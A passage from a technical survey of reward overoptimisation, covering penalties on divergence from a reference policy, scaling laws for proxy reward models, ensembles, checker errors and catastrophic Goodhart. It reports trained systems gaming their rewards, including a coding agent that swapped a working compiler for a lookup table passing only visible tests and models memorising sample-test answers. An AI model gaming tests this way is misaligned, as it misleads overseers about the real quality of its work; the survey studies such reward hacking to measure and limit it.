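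An example with four answers shows the effect. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers once in 2,000 draws, and a worthless answer otherwise. The safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing. After 1,000 comparisons there is a 14 per cent chance that neither rare answer has appeared, and a learner may then mistake the worthless one for the good one. With b = 0.05, DPO would then give the worthless rare answer 96 per cent of the time, while chi-squared preference optimisation would give it 0.5 per cent of the time and almost always choose the safe answer. A larger b would prevent DPO's failure in this example, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no value of b works.

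The guaranteed bound on regret against any policy with coverage C shrinks as √(C/n), where n is now the number of comparisons. The guarantee assumes that the model being trained can represent the ideal policy. The bound's constant factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards because of the Bradley–Terry model. When two answers are far apart in quality, judges almost always agree, so their choices carry little information about the size of the gap.

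The guarantee also depends on judges having consistent preferences. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, good coverage of the best policy is no longer enough. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that every algorithm then fails in some cases, no matter how many comparisons it has.

The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of summaries that beat a baseline.

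| b | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The two methods perform equally well at their best settings. Part of the gap at other settings must come from the chi-squared method's stronger penalty at the same b. Still, a developer who sets b too low or trains for too long loses far less with the chi-squared method, which matters when nobody can observe the true reward during training.

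### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Root-mean-square error depends on the proxy's units, so it is an awkward measure for a hand-written proxy such as the average speed of traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses correlation instead. It defines a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount.

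To state their guarantee, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let a policy's gain be its improvement over that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)].

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz argument again. In these units, the difference between the proxy and r times the true reward has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. Changing the policy can therefore shift the average of this difference by at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared).

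With a correlation of 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. A policy with a proxy gain of 1 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 has a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. A policy with a higher proxy gain of 1.2 at a divergence of 4 has no guaranteed true gain, because the penalty is 0.6 × √4 = 1.2.

For a system that acts over many steps, the divergence has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the choice of actions alone can almost never give such a guarantee. In their glucose simulation, a controller that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy at every step, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

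They tested five environments:

- In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. Unrestrained training produced cars that blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely.
- The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.
- The glucose proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In the language-model test, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one.
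- In a small grid world, a robot watering tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, from where every plant appeared to be watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The chi-squared column uses the divergence between situations and actions reached.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
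|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five settings, optimising the proxy without a penalty left the true reward well below that of the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty prevented this and improved on the reference policy every time, though only slightly in the pandemic setting. Much of its advantage comes from comparing situations instead of actions, since a KL penalty on the situations reached did even better in the pandemic setting (−10.24). Each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers could not identify without knowing the true reward.

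### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. They work out that worst case exactly. If g is the proxy gain, then in the same units

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − g²).

The true reward is r times the proxy plus a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. Likewise, any change in policy has one part that follows the proxy and a second part in directions that don't affect the proxy. In the worst case, the remainder of the true reward points in exactly the opposite direction to this second part.

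When the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain and divergence are both 1, the whole change follows the proxy, so the guaranteed gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5. At the same correlation, with a proxy gain of 1.2 and a divergence of 4, the new bound is 0.96 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0, the same as the old bound. The new bound is never lower than the old one, but both become positive at the same point. It therefore certifies no additional policies as improvements and only gives a better estimate of how large each improvement must be.

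Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. It had better worst-case reward than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising, since the method maximises worst-case reward. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly chosen reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new method had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of these correlations.

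They also found a weakness in how the earlier method estimates the chi-squared divergence, and the guarantee is unreliable if that estimate is inaccurate. The method uses a neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, but the network had received too little training. As a result, some policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the theorem gives no protection. Training the network more reduced the problem.

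### Stopping when the proxy's gains slow down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues match the amount of optimisation to the angle between the two reward functions. They use the same map of policies as Skalse and colleagues, with reward functions as sloping surfaces above it. The map has straight edges and corners because a policy can only do something between 0% and 100% of the time.

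Suppose training starts in the middle of the map and moves straight up the proxy's slope. If the uphill directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too. When training reaches an edge, it has to turn and follow the boundary. The proxy still rises in the new direction, but the true reward may fall. Each further edge turns training further from the proxy's original uphill direction, which explains why true reward can rise for a while and then fall.

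If the angle between the two uphill directions is known to be at most θ, this gives a stopping rule. When training moves at an angle a to the proxy's uphill direction, proxy reward rises at cos a times its fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the true uphill direction lies on the other side of the proxy's, at an angle of a + θ to the movement. True reward still rises if a + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos a is greater than sin θ. Training should therefore stop once proxy reward rises, per unit of distance on the map, at less than sin θ times its fastest rate. The cut-off is half the fastest rate when θ is 30 degrees, and 87 per cent of it when θ is 60 degrees.

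Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for choosing among all policies. It rewards movement in the proxy's direction and subtracts tan θ times any movement perpendicular to it. The worst-case formula of Liu and colleagues has the same form, with the correlation as cos θ, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

In experiments on small grid worlds, randomly generated environments and decision trees, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The experiments used randomly generated pairs of reward functions, blended to give a range of angles between them, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens with reward models trained on human judgements. The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

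A commenter on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the paper of the same name, objected that proxies usually fail because they stop resembling the goal outside familiar conditions, as happened with the cobra bounty. A bound on the overall angle between the proxy and the true reward assumes that this does not happen. One of the researchers largely agreed. The angle treats all situations and actions alike, so a proxy can look accurate under ordinary behaviour and still be at a wide angle to the true reward. Developers can estimate correlation under the reference policy from ordinary behaviour, but it puts no limit on errors elsewhere, so the optimised policy has to stay within the situations the reference policy reaches.

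### What developers have to know and give up

All these methods need a number that describes the proxy's error, and they can fail badly if that number understates it. Suppose developers believe that e is 0.01 and set b for a coverage of 16, which gives a regret bound of 0.08. If e is really 0.1, the same b gives a bound of 2.4. A policy with a proxy gain of 1 at a chi-squared divergence of 2 has a guaranteed true gain of 0.2 if the correlation is 0.8, but it could lose 0.37 if the correlation is really 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the true angle is wider than θ, their stopping rule may allow as much overoptimisation as having no rule.

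Such optimism is likely when errors are rare and large. If a test sample missed the bad answer in the thousand-answer example, the estimates of e and b would both be zero, and the system would maximise the proxy without restraint. The correlation r is no easier to establish, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

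A cautious figure for e is safer, but it makes the system pass up real improvements. Even with the correct e of 0.35, the regret bound in the thousand-answer example is about 2.2 against a policy that picks evenly from the 99 best sound answers. This bound is useless, although the penalised policy gets a true reward of about 0.79 when b is set by the formula. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but their bound is never above zero. Developers who relied only on the guarantee would then keep the reference policy.

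The bound is weak for good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, which are also a problem for quantilisers. If an excellent answer appears once in a million draws, its coverage coefficient C is a million, and e would have to be as low as 0.00005 to bring the bound of 2e√C down to 0.1. Some researchers therefore train the reference policy to produce good answers more often, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes.

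## The view that guarantees should describe the optimisers in use

A guarantee that assumes only a limit on the proxy's error has to allow for the worst errors within that limit. Real reward models may not have errors that bad, and real training may not find them if they do. In the thousand-answer example, the chi-squared penalty did far better than its regret bound guaranteed.

Some researchers prefer to run the optimiser that developers actually use, measure the true reward at several stages and fit a curve to the results. They can then make a safety claim about a specific training method, reference policy and reward model, stating how much optimisation is possible before true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues say they ran their experiments partly to predict how far developers can safely optimise against a learned reward model.

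### A reward model in place of people

Fitting such a curve takes many human judgements, because the effects are small and each point needs its own measurement. To avoid paying for these judgements, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

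With both methods, true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let the gain be the improvement in true reward over that policy. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d).

The positive numbers α and β take different values for each method and proxy. Roughly, α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. The second formula must be wrong very close to the reference policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

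The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β ln d. Solving for d and substituting back gives the entries in the table.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

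(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gain for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the highest gain occurs.)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at 1.25, when d is 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. With 60,000 draws the gain is still 1.16. Losing all of it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws, so the compute needed for sampling limits best-of-n long before then. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

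Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran the experiment with 60,000 draws, and the formula predicted the outcome well. This is evidence for the formula, because they could not have adjusted it to fit the new result. But sixty times as many draws increase d by only 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was modest.

### What moves the peak

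Larger proxies can be optimised further before true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows, roughly in step with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, α is nearly the same at every size, so β alone determines where true reward peaks. The peak is very sensitive to β. If α/β is 3, lowering β by 10 per cent almost doubles the number of nats at the peak. A 10 per cent error in estimating β would shift the forecast by a similar factor.

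More data also helps, although α and β change less regularly with data than with size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training for one pass on four times as many comparisons raised true reward substantially, while training for four passes on the original set left it unchanged.

The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference to overoptimisation. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same too, although a larger model might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

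Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, a KL penalty increased proxy reward but not true reward. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the penalty, because developers could have achieved as much true reward by training without it and stopping at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also use the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during optimisation. Suppose there are k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout. The total gain is then

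k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k).

The peak is now k times as far away and k times as high. This can't continue indefinitely, because the formula fails at very short distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though it has no separate reward model to overoptimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the summaries beat ones written by people. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, models often did best a quarter of the way through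 their first pass over the data, then got worse.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm the hump but do not show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons leaving much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and judges have compared the first two twice, preferring each once. DPO then only requires the policy to treat those two alike. A policy that gives each of them half the time satisfies the objective perfectly, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

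In these experiments the smallest model overoptimised most, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy made little difference. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a model trained with DPO serves as its own reward model, and small reward models were also less robust in the earlier experiments. Once size was taken into account, a model's accuracy in predicting the judges' choices had no clear relationship with its win rate. This is more troubling for developers, because they could not use that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

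### Several reward models at once

In 2023, two groups tried to reduce overoptimisation with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. The idea is that one model may give an answer too high a score, but all of them are less likely to do so.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. Neither scoring rule led to overoptimisation in best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, whereas a simple average did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, both rules reduced the decline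 in true reward, and a small KL penalty removed the rest. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a KL penalty twenty times as large, which considerably reduced the true reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores diverged once a policy had optimised one of them, most of all between reward models with different pretraining. Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, and Coste and colleagues had built their ensembles from reward models of this kind.

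Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better, but they could not correct an error that every member made. For example, summaries became too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too long when it measured general quality. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good.

### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues had no simple law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026 by combining their two limits on the true gain, one from the KL budget K and one from the number of comparisons M:

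gain ≤ v × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here v is the standard deviation of the normally distributed true rewards, and p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the answers in the data suit the prompt. Even someone who knew all their true rewards could do no better than pick the best one, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most v × √(2 ln N) above the mean. The limit therefore applies however developers use the comparisons, and whether or not the labels are noisy.

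Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to it. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking if the labels are accurate. A policy that picks the best of several suitable answers then achieves a gain of the same form, up to a constant factor, with ln(p√(2M)) replacing ln(1 + 2pM).

For very large M, the second logarithm is half the first, so the two gains differ by a factor of √2. The gap can be wider for realistic amounts of data. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the first logarithm is 8.7 nats and the second only 2.0, so the theory leaves considerable doubt about how large a budget this much data supports.

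Either way, more data allows little extra optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most about 0.7 nats, which is enough to double the number of draws in best-of-n. A budget of 20 nats would need at least 24 billion comparisons if p is 0.01, and the limit on the gain would be only about 50 per cent higher than with 300,000 comparisons.

### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold model and Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A reference policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of training data, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach on new prompts with up to 8,192 draws.

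For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for a straight line in M. But a curve based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. The experiments therefore strongly support a logarithmic relationship between peak gain and the amount of data, but give weaker support for the square root.

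The fit is impressive given that the true rewards were not normally distributed, although the theory assumes they are. However, Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gains may come partly from a wider variety of prompts. They fitted only the height of the peak, but a developer choosing a budget needs to know the KL divergence at which it occurs. They also reweighted a stored set of answers instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning.

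### Forecasts from human ratings

One way to do without a gold model is to measure a shorter stretch of the curve with real people. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that for an exponentially reweighted policy close to the reference policy, the gain is approximately

A × √KL + B × KL.

This is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with A for α and B for −β, now derived from theory. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and true reward times the standard deviation of the true reward. B depends on the true reward of answers with extreme proxy scores, which the correlation does not capture, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different curves.

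Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from several people's ratings of 30 per cent of a set of texts, then forecast the gain on the other 70 per cent. Including B made the forecasts more accurate than using A alone. But they tested the forecasts only up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19 nats by the usual formula. When they trained a model with DPO and scored it with a reward model, the gain was about half of what reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence.

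### Rewards from tests and checkers

Developers increasingly train models on tasks where a program can check the result, for instance by running tests on code. The proxy reward then depends on whether the answer passes these checks, and the curve can have a different shape.

Suppose a model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, and the tests accept every correct solution and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 correct and 8 wrong ones pass on average, so if the model keeps trying until one passes, the result is correct 71 per cent of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't change this percentage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which wrong solutions that passed the tests limited accuracy in this way, and the best number of attempts was often small.

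A decline can appear when the checker gives a score and the system keeps the highest one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring wrong one. With few draws, the averages matter most. With many, the winner tends to come from whichever group has the more widely spread scores. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. For normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up at about

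n = exp(m² / (2s²)),

where m is the difference between the two averages and s the difference between the two standard deviations. If m is 1, the turning point comes at about 7 draws when s is 0.5, at 3,000 when s is 0.25, and at 270,000 when s is 0.2. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore make the forecast useless.

Reinforcement learning can do damage even when the reward is a simple pass or fail, because it changes how often the model produces each kind of answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens. Suppose the share of answers that pass rises from 50 to 60 per cent during training, while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Reward rises, but correct answers fall from 45 to 42 per cent of the total.

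In practice, how soon this happens depends on the checker. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical questions, with another language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. When the checker was a weak model, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong checker, the score was still rising at the end of training.

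The criteria were incomplete even with a strong checker. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who assessed overall quality without it preferred the original model's. A curve based on the list alone would have shown steady improvement, but the answers improved mainly in completeness and became less accurate, relevant and concise.

### Agents

Agents do longer tasks, which give a search more ways to exploit a checker. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with tests that the agent could run any number of times. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

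Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden test scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Letting an agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search later replaced it with a program that looked up stored answers and passed 97 per cent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

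Robots can show a similar decline. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot controller proposes several actions and a flawed model of their consequences picks one. On one group of tasks, the rate of safe completion fell from 82 per cent with 30 proposals to 70 per cent with 75. On another task, more proposals raised the predicted reward but lowered the real reward, which showed no initial improvement. These cases were selected because they show the effect clearly, so they do not indicate how common it is.

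A model can exploit the visible reward without distorting the result that developers care about. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 programs written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty used shortcuts, mostly memorised answers to the sample tests, but 59 of these failed all the hidden tests, so the shortcuts hardly affected the benchmark score. Developers could tell because they had a second set of tests that the model could not see.

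### Why training cannot measure itself

Such independent measurements are essential because, as Moya and colleagues prove, a complete record of training, including every answer, reward and parameter, cannot show whether a checker is accepting wrong answers. Their proof compares two possible worlds with the same checker. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so it produces the same records in both worlds, and no monitor that sees only those records can tell the worlds apart.

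Someone therefore has to audit a sample of accepted answers by other means. In experiments with a language model, Moya and colleagues used such audits to correct the training, which reversed a decline in correctness.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, points out that a checker's published accuracy figures stop holding once developers optimise a policy against it. Those figures therefore can't replace a guarantee that describes the optimiser in use.

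Warning signs that take less compute may still be useful. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely their model was to write the same answers with and without the list of criteria in its prompt. The difference closely followed the scores from a panel of stronger models, and it pointed to a stopping time within 100 steps of the best one. This method worked in all four of their main training runs, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it always will.

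For best-of-n and similar methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, true reward has at most one peak as the amount of search increases. It also gives a procedure for finding the amount of search that reaches this peak, without going past it or stopping at a false peak. The procedure needs a sample of true rewards to start with.

### From a curve to a safety claim

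A measured curve is good evidence about the average quality of another system trained in nearly the same way. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, or whether to spend money on a larger reward model or more data. It is much weaker evidence for claims about catastrophe.

Many of these curves treat a model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues print some answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness in a road, and the gold model scored it 0.55. In such an experiment, any error that the gold model and the proxy share counts as an improvement. The experiment also leaves out the differences between people's judgements and what they really want, so true reward might peak earlier with real people.

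Most of the fitted laws also concern single answers to single prompts. The growth of the gap in SpecBench suggests that a curve fitted to short tasks could be too optimistic about long ones.

Averages can hide rare disasters, even when a test is large enough to contain some. If one answer in 10,000 is disastrous and cancels the benefit of 100 ordinary improvements, it lowers the average gain by only 1 per cent.

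The thousand-answer example shows how badly a forecast can then go wrong. Suppose developers measure the exact true reward of best-of-2 and best-of-4, and use the results to find α and β in the best-of-n formula. They would expect true reward to keep rising until about 500,000 draws, and to be about 1.09 at 1,000 draws. It actually peaks at nine draws and is about −6 at 1,000. Testing with a few hundred draws would reveal this bad answer, but revealing one a thousand times rarer would take about a thousand times as many draws.

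Finally, each curve applies to only one optimisation method. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning already need different formulas, and KL divergence does not measure how strongly each one optimises on a common scale. A new algorithm, or an agent with new tools, would need new measurements.

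## What happens to outcomes the reference policy almost never produces

A disaster that happens once in a billion answers hardly affects average quality, so it barely shows up in measured curves. Limits on optimisation are supposed to help by holding the system close to a reference policy that almost never causes a disaster. Whether this keeps disasters rare depends on how one measures closeness, and on whether the reference policy is as safe as the people it imitates.

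### One event in a billion

Suppose the reference policy causes some disaster with probability d, equal to one in a billion. We compare a KL cap of 10 nats, a chi-squared cap, and the cap on probability ratios that a quantiliser obeys. To make these limits comparable, we set them so that the same quantiliser exactly meets each one. This quantiliser has q = e⁻¹⁰, so it keeps the top 1 in 22,026 of the reference policy's output, and its KL divergence is exactly 10 nats. The three limits differ in which other policies they allow.

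Let p be the probability of the disaster under the optimised policy. The cheapest way to reach a given p is to multiply the probability of every disastrous answer by p/d and that of every other answer by (1 − p)/(1 − d). The KL divergence is then

p × ln(p/d) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − d)).

At p = 0.5 the first term is 10.01 and the second is −0.35, so the total is 9.67 nats. The cap of 10 nats therefore allows the disaster with probability up to p = 0.516.

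The chi-squared cap limits the average squared probability ratio, which is one plus the divergence. The quantiliser has a ratio of 1/q on a fraction q of the reference policy's output and zero elsewhere, so its average squared ratio is 1/q, or 22,026. A policy that causes the disaster with probability p has an average squared ratio of about p²/d + 1. Setting the two equal gives p = √(22,025 × d), or about 0.5 per cent.

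The quantiliser never makes any outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so it causes the disaster with probability at most d/q, or about 2 in 100,000.

| Probability under the reference policy | KL cap of 10 nats | Chi-squared cap | Quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1.3 | 1 in 6.7 | 1 in 45 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.9 | 1 in 213 | 1 in 45,000 |
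| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2.6 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 45 million |
| 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 3.9 | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 45 trillion |

The KL column barely changes because making an event certain requires a divergence of only ln(1/d) nats, which rises by just 6.9 nats if the event becomes a thousand times rarer.

All three limits apply to Rényi divergences, a family of measures that Zhang and colleagues use to study reward models. KL divergence has order 1, the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio has infinite order. Our quantiliser has a divergence of 10 at every order. Developers can also limit the divergence at an order in between. For example, a limit of 10 at order 4 allows the one-in-a-billion disaster about once in 3,100 answers.

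These figures are upper limits, and an optimiser would reach them only if the proxy scored the disaster very highly. Suppose that sound answers have normally distributed proxy rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without the disaster, a KL penalty with b = 0.224 would then move the policy about 10 nats from the reference policy. If the proxy gives the one-in-a-billion disaster a score of 6, the optimised policy causes it 2 per cent of the time. With a score of 7 this rises to 64 per cent, and with a score of 8 to 99 per cent. Sound answers score above 6 about once in a billion draws, so to become likely the disaster needs to score only a little higher than sound answers of the same rarity. The risk therefore depends heavily on how often reward models make very large errors.

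### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail completely when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. They call a tail heavy if the chance that the reward exceeds t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Policies can then make the average proxy reward as high as one likes with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

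The proof constructs such a policy by taking a high threshold t and a number c, and raising the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t. The relative probabilities within this group stay the same, as do those among the remaining answers. The high-scoring answers now contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/tail), where "tail" is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. Because the tail is heavy, for any positive number a, ln(1/tail) is below a × t once t is large enough, which makes this bound less than a × c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

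Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. Both policies in the table then raise the average proxy reward by about 15.

| Threshold | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

If the tail were exponential instead, with a chance e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same trick would require about 10 nats at any high threshold. With a normal tail, the number of nats would rise with the threshold.

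The chi-squared divergence grows as the KL divergence shrinks, so a chi-squared cap blocks the trick. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward bounded, provided the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but not the 1/t³ tail above, for which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound because the variance is finite.

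The theorem applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and any reweighting of complete answers can be produced by choosing tokens one at a time, with the same total KL divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, the light-tailed KL bound implies that a policy this close to the reference policy can gain almost no true reward, even though its proxy reward can be enormous.

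"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. The policy rarely gives extreme answers, and the theorem does not establish how bad they are.

A different optimiser may not achieve a higher true reward on average. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that, like a quantiliser, picks at random from answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. A quantiliser with a very small q can therefore keep a disaster rare without improving on the reference policy's average true reward.

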